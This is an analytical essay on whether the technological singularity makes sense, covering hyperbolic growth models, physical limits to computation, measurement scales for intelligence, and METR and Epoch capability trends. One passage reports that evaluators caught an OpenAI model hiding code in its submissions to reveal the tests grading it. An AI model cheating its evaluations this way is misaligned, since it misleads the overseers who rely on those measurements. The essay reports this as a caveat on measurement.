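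Economic growth did not slow down as population growth did, so some researchers have looked for the singularity in economic output. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* reports that world output from year 1 to 1973 closely follows a quadratic hyperbola, in which output quadruples each time the time left until the singularity halves. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman (2020) used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and added random shocks to the growth equation, which gave a range of possible dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. Roodman took the result as a sign that the system is unstable and did not expect output to become infinite. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the same kind of model could also produce a collapse.

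Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that the record supports any of this. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he argues that the figures for ancient times are little better than guesses, and that the Industrial Revolution accounts for much of the apparent acceleration. Von Foerster's case supports Garfinkel's doubts. The formula gives about 95 million people for year 1, whereas *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* uses an estimate of 300 million. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO$_2$ Emissions* finds a hyperbola only after 1700, so the pattern covers three centuries of data rather than twenty.

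The same history can also be described without any quantity becoming infinite. Hutter quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who divides the past into phases of exponential growth. By his estimate, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. If a fourth phase follows, the economy might double every month or even every week, but its growth would still be exponential.

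In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Andrey Korotayev, a Russian researcher who studies long-run social growth, showed that Kurzweil's chart of milestones fits a hyperbola that becomes infinite around 2029, and that a similar list by the physicist Alexander Panov gives 2027. But Korotayev sees these dates as a turning point after which change will slow down. His best example is world population, although its growth rate began falling more than sixty years before the date when its formula becomes infinite.

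### The speed explosion

The purest argument for an infinite date is about computers and needs no historical data. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described an "infinity point", which a community of machine researchers would reach by doubling its own speed in ever shorter times. Hutter quotes a compact version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once machines as capable as people do the research, they take two years to double their speed. They then work twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of research takes one calendar year, and the one after that takes six months. The total is

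2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

and within those four years the speed doubles infinitely often. If speed rises smoothly instead of in jumps, this is once more the equation with e = 1, and the infinite date comes after about 2.9 years.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers combined the speed explosion with Good's intelligence explosion. In his example, each machine takes two years of its own time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. After fifty generations, speed has grown about 10¹⁵ times, but intelligence only about 117 times. Infinitely many generations must then fit into just over a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels about 34 metres.

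The literal speed explosion is a consistent idea, although that does not make it possible in our universe. In *Tasks and Super-Tasks* (1954), the philosopher James Thomson imagined a lamp that someone switches on and off infinitely often in two minutes, and asked whether it would be on or off at the end. Neither answer seems right, but there is no contradiction, because the description covers only the moments before the two minutes are up and leaves the final state open. Similarly, a definite generation of machines is at work at every moment before the end of year four, but there is no answer for the end of year four itself. Hutter adds that some physical theories, taken in isolation, would permit infinite computation in finite time.

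### Physical limits

Chalmers and Hutter both concede that the laws of physics will probably prevent a literal infinity. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated one limit in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000). Quantum mechanics restricts how quickly a system with a given energy can move between distinct states, so a one-kilogram computer that could use all its mass as energy could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Hutter cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second for the human brain. Starting from the upper estimate, computing speed would reach Lloyd's limit after about 115 doublings.

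Machines with a limited computing speed per kilogram could still increase their total computing power by using more matter. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which improves a fixed amount of matter until it is the best computer physics allows ("computronium"), from an outward explosion, which turns more and more matter into computers. The speed of light limits the outward explosion. Machines that set out from Earth can reach only a finite volume by any given date, and if matter is spread evenly, the amount within reach grows at most with the cube of the time. Since the amount of matter and its computing speed per kilogram are both finite, total computing power is finite on every date.

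Building the machines also takes time, and this matters long before these limits do. Suppose that each generation in Yudkowsky's series needs an extra month of manufacturing that never gets faster. The total time for twenty generations rises from just under four years to about five years and eight months. After that, speed doubles about once a month but never becomes infinite. Any fixed delay, however short, has this effect, because infinitely many generations would then take an infinite amount of time.

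### What a breaking drop tells physicists

Physicists often meet equations that give infinite values, and they don't simply discard those equations. Batterman's breaking drop is an example. Surface tension squeezes the drop's neck with a pressure inversely proportional to its radius, so the neck thins faster as it gets thinner. In the equations for a continuous fluid, the radius shrinks in proportion to the two-thirds power of the time remaining. It is about 0.3 millimetres a thousandth of a second before the break and about 3 micrometres a millionth of a second before. At the break, the equations give an infinite pressure and an infinite speed of thinning.

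Physicists conclude that the continuum equations must fail before the moment when they predict infinite pressure. A water molecule is about 0.3 nanometres across, so when the drop's neck is only a few nanometres wide, the jostling of individual molecules takes over and the pressure stays finite. The drop still breaks extremely close to the calculated moment.

*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* likewise treats its date for humanity as a transition to new behaviour that the finite size of the system will smooth out. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because physicists have tested the continuum equations on many flows in which no quantity becomes infinite, and they know from separate evidence what molecules are and how big they are. For population, the closest equivalent of a molecule is a human generation, since the total can hardly keep doubling in less time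 than children take to grow up.

In the simple hyperbolic formula for world population, the yearly increase is a constant divided by the square of the time left before the population becomes infinite. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza added the square of the generation time to the denominator, so that the denominator never reaches zero. *Models of the World human population growth* gives the generation time as about 45 years. With von Foerster's 179 billion as the constant, the yearly increase peaks at about 88 million people and then declines, and the total population levels off.

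The generation time also shows how early a formula can become unreliable. The doubling time on von Foerster's curve fell below 45 years in about 1937, almost ninety years before the curve becomes infinite. The continuum equations for a drop, by contrast, hold until a tiny fraction of a second before their blow-up. A blow-up date is therefore only the latest date by which a formula must fail. It can't be used to predict what will happen instead, such as the drop breaking in two or the population leveling off.

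Showing that an equation breaks down near its blow-up does not prove that growth stays finite. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola by keeping only the first terms of an exponential feedback, an approximation that fails as the population becomes large. But the neglected terms are all positive, so restoring them would speed up growth and bring the blow-up date forward. Ruling out infinity requires a process that holds growth back.

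### Does it matter that growth stays finite?

Defenders of the singularity can grant all this and reply that a singularity doesn't require anything to become infinite. Chalmers thinks machines far beyond human speed and intelligence within a few years would be remarkable enough, even if some limit eventually stopped further progress. Hutter says turning the planet into computronium would be a reasonable approximation to a true singularity.

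This reply answers the objection from physical limits. Even if each generation takes a month to manufacture, the speed explosion still yields a millionfold increase in less than six years. A change can be sudden without any quantity becoming infinite, as when water boils in a kettle. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 1,000, growth starts at 2 per cent a year, and after half a century the quantity rises from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling in about eight months.

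If the ceiling is 10 instead of 1,000, though, the rise from 10 to 90 per cent of it takes 66 years, and nobody living through that period would notice a break. Lloyd's limit is the highest the ceiling could be, and the actual one may be far lower, just as population growth slowed long before people ran out of physical space.

Other obstacles could prevent a large finite increase as well as an infinite one. Yudkowsky's series assumes that every doubling of speed takes the same two years of work. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the machines' extra speed only offsets the extra work, and speed keeps doubling every two years. If each takes three times as much work as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and progress slows. The vast gap between brains and computronium doesn't guarantee a large increase, because the machines might never close much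 of it.

Replacing infinity with a finite level also gives up the exact date. "Far beyond human levels in a short time" needs two thresholds, one for how far and one for how fast, whereas "infinite" needs none. Hutter accepts that if engineering difficulties end the process early, the result may resemble one of Hanson's transitions between growth phases, or something even less spectacular. The finite version can be coherent once someone has set the thresholds, but the early part of a growth curve provides almost no evidence about whether growth will reach them.

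## Does the singularity depend on how intelligence is measured?

The threshold "far beyond human intelligence" has no obvious unit. Anyone can count people or time a computer, but there is no agreed way to measure a machine's intelligence. Whether machine intelligence has doubled, or its growth is accelerating, may therefore depend on how one assigns numbers to intelligence.

### Order, intervals and ratios

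In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured. Seven years later its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" means. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens thought they could agree more easily if they recognised several kinds of measurement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and he classified the rules by how much the numbers can change without losing information. On the loosest scale, the nominal, numbers are only names, like those on football shirts. The other three scales bear on the singularity.

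| Scale | Changes that lose no information | Example | Strongest claim about machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | hardness of minerals | B is more intelligent than A |
| Interval | multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | degrees Celsius | the second gain was twice the first |
| Ratio | multiplying by a positive constant | length, duration | B is twice as intelligent as A |

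The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science* gives the standard example that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the temperatures are 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of 1.6, and measured from absolute zero the ratio is only 1.1. A statement about numbers is meaningful, in the sense used here, if every permitted change of scale preserves its truth or falsity. "Twice as hot" is therefore not meaningful in Celsius, but "the second rise in temperature was twice the first" is, since adding a constant to every reading doesn't change the rises.

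Stevens classified intelligence scales as ordinal. He thought that the better tests try to approximate an interval scale, and that nobody needs to define zero intelligence. But without a zero, describing scientists as "a thousand times more intelligent" than today's, as Kurzweil does, doesn't specify how intelligent they are.

Statisticians have long criticised Stevens's scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to its revival as a guide for designing statistical software. Stevens conceded that researchers often get fruitful results by averaging scores that are, strictly speaking, only ordinal. This dispute is about which calculations are worth doing. An average can be useful for choosing students or comparing schools, but that does not make it meaningful to say that one mind is twice as intelligent as another.

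### Straight lines and explosions

Suppose that five generations of machines score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on some test. The gains keep growing, so progress appears to accelerate. Replacing each score with its base-2 logarithm gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and progress appears steady. Adding one to each of these and taking base-2 logarithms again gives roughly 0, 1, 1.6, 2 and 2.3, and progress appears to slow down. All three scales rank the machines in the same order, so if we know only that order, "accelerating", "steady" and "slowing" are equally good descriptions of their progress.

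In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) defines the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. He raises the objection that exponential growth is linear if intelligence is measured logarithmically, but he calls this a quibble and sets it aside by assuming that some "appropriate and reasonable scale" exists.

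But the quibble also applies to one of his main arguments, that returns will diminish. Walsh writes that if each generation improves by only half as much as the one before, a system will never more than double its intelligence. Its scores might be 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. But if each score x is replaced with 1/(2 − x), the same machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is exponential growth.

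The objection is much weaker for quantities that have a ratio scale. Plotting a bacterial colony that doubles every hour on a logarithmic scale gives a straight line, but it doesn't change how fast the colony grows or when it runs out of food. World population and computing speed also have ratio scales. Von Foerster's forecast that population would become infinite in 2026 was wrong, but the infinity did not come from an odd choice of units. Intelligence has no comparable fixed scale, because nobody has a way to show that one machine is twice as intelligent as another.

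### Hutter's chess programs

Measuring on a bounded scale removes an infinity, but taking logarithms doesn't, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Hutter shows the effect of a bounded scale with chess. A perfect player would search every possible continuation to the end of the game, which may be beyond any computer in our universe. If perfect play has a skill of 1 and the best available program has skill t at time t, then skill rises steadily from 0 towards 1 without exploding.

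We can also measure the same programs by 1/(1 − I), where I is the original skill. A skill of 0.5 becomes 2, 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100 and 0.999 becomes 1,000. The new measure has a finite-time singularity, becoming infinite at time 1, even though the original skill of the same programs climbs steadily. If Hutter's unit of time is fifty years, the new measure is the hyperbola 50/(50 − t) from the earlier example, which started at 1 and became infinite in year 50.

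Hutter prefers the original scale. He argues that an extra 0.001 of skill makes a program only slightly more intelligent, and that a program that plays perfectly is a thousand times as intelligent as one with a skill of 0.001, not infinitely more intelligent. This seems reasonable, but it assumes that the original numbers measure amounts of intelligence, so that equal steps are equal gains, which is the point in dispute.

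Chess players use a scale of the other kind. In the Elo system, a player who can expect to score 90 per cent against an opponent is rated about 380 points higher. The gap is about 800 points for an expected score of 99 per cent and about 1,200 for 99.9 per cent. The scale rests on more than intuition, because differences in rating predict fairly well how players who have never met will score against each other. A player who won every game would have no finite rating, but this would mean only that the player always won.

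### Is there a most intelligent possible agent?

Chess is one narrow activity. For intelligence in general, Hutter turns to a definition that he developed with the AI researcher Shane Legg, on which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In mathematical form, an agent's intelligence is

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) · V

where the sum runs over all computable environments. V is the reward that the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for much more than complicated ones. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

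Υ always lies between 0 and 1, and AIXI is the agent with the highest possible value. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run this procedure exactly, so real machines could approach AIXI but never equal it.

Hutter says that, at face value, such a bound makes an intelligence explosion impossible. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, a perfect player could get faster but never better. But the bound depends partly on the choice of scale. Anyone can compress an unlimited scale into the range from 0 to 1, and measuring by 1/(M − Υ), where M is AIXI's own score, would put AIXI at infinity. Such changes keep agents in the same order, so there is still a best agent, but we can't tell from the order how far below it people are.

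The bound excludes an infinite Υ but very little else. Hutter doubts that people already achieve their goals nearly as well as possible, though he says he can't rule it out. If they fall far short, machines could still undergo an explosion in his weaker sense, a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level. Even near the limit, he suggests, a tiny lead in Υ might decide which agent survives, as a split second decides a race.

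The measure also depends on the choice of programming language, which rescaling can't fix. Changing the language changes the length of the shortest program, and therefore the weights, so two agents that are good at different things can swap places in the ranking. An agent is certain to stay ahead of its rival under any weights only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some.

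### The proportionality thesis

The best-known philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion relies on ratios. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) calls the argument's crucial assumption a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on.

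Chalmers first supposes that each generation exceeds the last by a fixed difference, but notes that any number of such differences might not add up to superintelligence. He therefore treats each gain as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of the human level, such as a hundred. He also considers how the thesis might fail if the gains shrink. If a gain of 10 per cent led to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

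Percentage gains have no definite meaning on an interval scale. An increase in IQ from 100 to 110 is a gain of 10 per cent only because the makers of the tests set the average at 100 by convention. If they had set it at 200, the same increase would be a gain of 5 per cent. The proportionality thesis could then hold on one version of the test and fail on the other, although both contain the same information.

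Chalmers accepts that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there will almost certainly be a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with our intuitive sense of intelligence. That sense may be good enough to rank people above mice, but it's much less clear that we could use it to distinguish a 10 per cent gain from a 5 per cent gain in machines more intelligent than any person.

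Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs two capacities, which he calls G and H. G amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more still. H is something people care about, and it rises when G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If G explodes, H explodes too. Chalmers thinks this is more plausible when H is the capacity to do science than when it is the capacity to be happy.

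This answers the complaint that there is no such thing as intelligence, but it still requires a ratio scale. In his formal version, each capacity has a numerical measure, and G counts as self-amplifying only if certain ratios hold. He requires only that the measure put systems in the right order, though he suggests that its degrees might also have to correspond to real degrees of the capacity. If only order matters, the ratio requirement is too easy to meet. Walsh's machines, whose scores rose from 1 towards 2, would qualify if each score x were replaced by 1/(2 − x), which keeps them in the same order.

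The argument then depends on H. Someone who rescales G so that it grows explosively must still show that the machines prove more theorems or cure more diseases, both of which can be counted. Chalmers's second version is therefore an improvement, provided that H has its own units.

### Three curves for the same models

Current measures of AI show how much the choice matters. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Many other tests are scored by the percentage of questions answered correctly.

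The best score on Epoch's index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and the later page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Since the spring of 2024 it has risen almost linearly, by about 15 points a year, which is faster than before. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes. That is a 61-fold increase, while the index rose by 19 per cent between the same two models.

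The two results are consistent. The 19 per cent figure has no meaning, because Epoch sets the zero of the index by convention. The 61-fold rise amounts to almost six doublings, or one for every four points on the index. Over this period the index behaved roughly like the logarithm of the horizon, so linear growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

The table below adds a percentage score to an idealised version of this pattern. The index rises by 15 points a year and the horizon doubles every four months, the rate that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's original chart. The last column shows the score on a fixed test of eight-hour tasks, assuming the odds of success quadruple every year.

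| Year | Index | Time horizon | Success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.5 minutes | 6% |
| 1 | 115 | 1 hour | 20% |
| 2 | 130 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 3 | 145 | 64 hours | 80% |
| 4 | 160 | 512 hours | 94% |
| 5 | 175 | 4,096 hours | 98% |

Progress looks steady in the second column and explosive in the third. In the last column, it appears to speed up and then nearly stop, because no score can exceed 100 per cent.

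A model with twice the horizon need not have twice the ability. Hours form a ratio scale, but they measure the length of the tasks. Suppose that a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. If it makes no fatal mistake in 99 per cent of its hours, its 50 per cent horizon is about 69 hours. At 99.9 per cent the horizon is about 693 hours, and at 100 per cent it is infinite, which means only that the model no longer makes fatal mistakes. This is Hutter's chess example again, with reliability in place of skill. The stretched scale is useful here, because an employer with a 600-hour project cares a great deal about the difference between 99 and 99.9 per cent.

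METR has also warned about the limits of its measurements. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, but called estimates above 16 hours unreliable because the suite had too few long tasks. In June METR (2026) reported that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. For instance, the model had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to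 measure.

Even the straight-line trend on the index may now be steepening. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, examining how fast the company's models were improving. According to Infobae's news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), progress on the benchmark index that Anthropic uses had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the evidence for a lasting speed-up depends on unreleased models. The public models alone could still be explained by a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate.

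"1.9 times as fast" compares two rates of gain, so it is meaningful on an interval scale, which requires a point on the index to represent the same amount of progress at 165 as at 140. METR gave a reason to doubt this, noting that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

### Which measure should count?

The argument for an intelligence explosion is about machines that speed up AI research, so there is good reason to prefer a measure of capability that predicts how fast that research goes. It is unclear how well existing measures do this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the charts imply. He also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon, the length of task that models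 complete with 80 per cent success, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

METR's newer tests are further evidence of this. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful, and that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Computers can check code and mathematics automatically, so it is easier to train and test models on them. If research increasingly depends on judgement, an index built from checkable tasks could keep rising with little benefit to research.

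METR has begun to assess AI's effect on research directly. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, to help judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. The advantage of this approach is that research speed can be measured in calendar time, which doesn't depend on how capability is scored. If a laboratory reaches some level of capability in one year with AI's help and would have needed two without it, AI has doubled its speed, whatever number anyone gives to that level.

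The disadvantage is that nobody can observe what the laboratory would have done that year without help. Asking researchers to estimate it is a poor substitute. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees estimated their own speed-up at up to twelvefold. According to Infobae, METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

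Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, deny that there is a "single ladder" of intelligence "that humans and machines are climbing", as quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* They say AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. Chalmers similarly warns that although people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, this pattern need not hold for machines.

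If Riemer and Peter are right, the question of whether AI is now more intelligent than people has no definite answer while machines lead at some tasks and trail at others, because any overall score depends on how much each task counts. But Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, so it would rank above people no matter how the activities were weighted.

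An intelligence explosion doesn't require a single scale of intelligence either, because the skills used in AI research could improve rapidly without the rest. But anyone who says that this is happening has to name those skills and say how they measure them. According to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Altman and Musk have not done so. The Week quotes him as complaining that none of the executives who announce the singularity "has actually defined what they mean".

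## Does the singularity depend on the time span and the observer?

People who agree on how to measure progress can still disagree about whether it has broken with the past, because the answer also depends on how much history they look at and when they are looking. The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks this invalidates the whole idea of a singularity. In his 2006 Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he argued that the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer. He reposted the essay in 2026 because people still believed they were living through a singularity.

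### Why an exponential always looks steep

Suppose a quantity doubles every five years, and someone plots its last fifty years on an ordinary chart, scaled so that the latest value touches the top. The curve is at a quarter of its full height ten years before the end, 6 per cent twenty years before, and below 2 per cent thirty years before. These percentages depend only on the doubling time, so a chart that ends in 1800 has the same shape as one that ends in 2026. On both, the curve looks almost flat for decades and then rises steeply just before the end.

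Kelly's essay includes plots by Philip Winston, who repeatedly extended an exponential curve. On the first plot, the curve becomes almost vertical after thirty years. On a plot that covers ten more years, that stretch looks flat and the curve looks vertical at its new end. Kelly concludes that every point on an exponential is a singularity and that the term is therefore meaningless.

### The countdown chart

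Kelly also criticizes Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which plots milestones in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how long the next one took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The milestones lie close to a straight line.

The chart stopped some thirty years short of the present. Kevin Drum, who wrote for the Washington Monthly, extended the line, and the result suggested that the singularity was happening in 2006. Kelly adds that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that it was happening then. (Franklin died in 1790, but any date will do.)

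The straight line represents hyperbolic growth, which is faster than the exponential growth Kelly takes it for. The wait for each new milestone is a fixed fraction of the time between the previous milestone and the present. If the fraction is a half, a milestone 1,000 years ago is followed by others 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and infinitely many fit in before today. The growth becomes infinite today because the axis measures time in "years before the present", which puts zero at the present, whenever that is.

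The older milestones can't correct this. An event 10,000 years before 2005 is 9,795 years before 1800 and 10,024 years before 2029, the date of the mathematical singularity that Korotayev calculated from Kurzweil's milestones. The difference of about 2 per cent is too small to see on a chart covering four billion years. Only the most recent milestones can distinguish between these dates, and their importance is the hardest to judge.

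Kelly goes too far when he says that any chart with two logarithmic axes will show a singularity at time zero. If milestones had come once every hundred million years, Kurzweil's chart would show a flat row of points. But the choice of milestones can produce the slope. Someone who picks two or three events for each tenfold step back in time will get roughly the same straight line whatever actually happened. Kurzweil's list counts the computer and the personal computer as separate milestones, but it treats farming, which people developed on several continents over thousands of years, as a single event.

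Hutter warns about this kind of selection and credits the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber with the point. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber suggested that memories and history books may devote equal space to ever shorter intervals as they approach the present. Kurzweil had tried to rule out selection by plotting fifteen lists of milestones from different sources, which followed much the same trend. This makes it unlikely that he picked events to fit the line, but people from the same century can share the same bias. A list from Franklin's time would be a better check. If modern lists leave out most of the eighteenth-century events on it, milestones cluster near the present at least partly because of when the lists were written.

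### Kurzweil's reply

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but he called Drum's extension of the chart "utterly invalid". He wrote that a straight line can be extended only when the time axis is linear, and that even then the forecaster has to check that the technology will not reach its limits. On a logarithmic time axis, equal steps run from thirty years ago to three years ago, then to about four months ago, then to eleven days ago, so extending the line would require a new milestone every few days. Kurzweil said the chart was meant to show only that change has accelerated, although its title, "Countdown", suggests an approaching event.

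He defended the singularity on other grounds. He repeated that he meant a black hole's horizon, so infinity was irrelevant, and he argued that smooth growth can become transformative at certain absolute levels. When Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, it interested a few thousand scientists. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. Both increases are three doublings and look identical on a logarithmic plot, but the second had far greater consequences.

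This is a good answer to Kelly, because its threshold depends on world population, which did not double every year along with the network. Anyone who calculates when the network will have one node for every ten people gets the same date, whether the chart ends in 1985 or 1995. Kurzweil's threshold for AI is the computing power needed to simulate a human brain, which he estimates at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. If computing power doubles every year, even this hundredfold uncertainty moves the date by less than seven years.

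But a definite date for crossing a threshold doesn't prove that anything will happen then. Kurzweil himself says his figure covers only the hardware. There are also many possible thresholds, and one will always lie just ahead, so the problem of Kelly's mirage returns unless the forecaster names the threshold in advance and explains why it matters. An exponential's growth rate also doesn't change when it crosses a threshold, so any break is in the technology's effects rather than its trend.

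Hyperbolic growth is a more direct exception to Kelly's argument, because its doubling times keep shrinking. A hyperbola looks the same from everywhere if the observer shrinks the time axis in proportion to the time left before the infinite date, as the countdown chart does, but human lives don't shrink with it. A forty-year career spans less than one doubling if it starts a century before that date, and more than five if it starts 41 years before. On an exponential, every forty-year career spans the same number of doublings.

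Kurzweil could have made a similar argument, since he claims in his book that the growth rate of computing is itself rising. He gave up one of his best replies when he accepted Kelly's description of information technology as an ordinary exponential.

### Sudden in the rocks, gradual for the animals

Kelly also argues, without relying on the shape of a curve, that people inside a great transition cannot perceive it. Language was a singularity of sorts, but he finds it absurd to imagine someone at a campfire 100,000 years ago telling his friends that they were all talking. Life seemed ordinary throughout, and only people who already had language could look back and see the change.

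Biologists have had a similar argument about evolution. In *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972), the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed that most species barely change for millions of years and that new ones appear abruptly in the fossil record. Richard Dawkins replied in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that this was still gradual evolution, using a calculation by the botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins. In Stebbins's example, the descendants of a mouse-sized animal reach the size of an elephant in 12,000 generations. Each generation is only about 0.1 per cent heavier than the last, which no observer would notice among the ordinary differences between individuals. At five years per generation, the change takes 60,000 years, which is too short for ordinary geological dating to measure.

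The same change therefore looks sudden in the fossil record, even though the animals living through it could not have noticed it. But a coarse time resolution does not make every change look sudden. If the animals had grown steadily for forty million years, the fossils could show every stage. Eldredge and Gould's pattern requires long periods with little change, which a pure exponential does not have. Whether a species had such periods is a factual question.

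### Was the Industrial Revolution a revolution?

Historians disagree about how sudden the Industrial Revolution was. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, in *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962), estimated that British output per person grew by about 1.6 per cent a year between 1801 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts, in *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (1985), reduced this to about 0.5 per cent, which lengthens the time output per person takes to double from 43 years to more than 130. At that rate it would be hard to find any decade in which the economy visibly changed course.

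Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson replied in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992) that national averages hide radical change in particular regions and industries. Cotton is the most famous case. Britain used about 2.5 million pounds of raw cotton in 1760 and 366 million by the late 1830s, so its consumption doubled roughly every eleven years.

Part of this dispute is about facts, since output per person can't have grown at both 0.5 and 1.6 per cent a year. But Crafts can be right about the nation while Berg and Hudson are right about the cotton towns. Even growth of 0.5 per cent a year is a sharp break compared with the preceding thousands of years, when output per person hardly rose.

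The Industrial Revolution is also evidence against Kelly's claim that transitions are invisible from within, because people living through it did notice it, though late. Adam Smith and David Ricardo, who lived through its early decades, expected growth to end in a stationary state. But by 1845 Friedrich Engels was writing about an industrial revolution that had transformed the whole of civil society.

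### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes long periods of steady exponential growth with rapid changes between them. The table shows what his later, rounded doubling times, which Hutter quotes, would mean over a seventy-year life.

| Growth mode | Doubling time of the economy | Growth in seventy years |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | 0.02 per cent |
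| Farming | 900 years | about 6 per cent |
| Industry | 15 years | about 25-fold |
| Possible next mode | one month | about 10²⁵³-fold |

The last figure is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so an economy could not keep doubling every month for anywhere near a lifetime. Hanson said that the record only weakly suggests a new mode. It contains just two changes of mode, one that made growth nearly 300 times faster and another that made it 60 times faster. Doubling every month would be 180 times faster than today, which is within that range, but doubling every week, which Hanson also suggested, would be nearly 800 times faster.

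Kelly's argument holds within each of Hanson's modes, where growth is exponential and looks the same from every date, but not across the transitions between them, because anyone with good enough records could see that the doubling time had changed.

Whether people notice a change of growth mode as it happens depends on how long it takes. If the shift from farming to industrial growth took two centuries, it lasted less than a quarter of the farming era's doubling time, but some seven generations lived through it. A new transition that lasted the same fraction of a fifteen-year doubling time would take little more than three years. Kelly's examples of imperceptible change, such as the origin of language, were all slow compared with a human life, but the next transition might not be.

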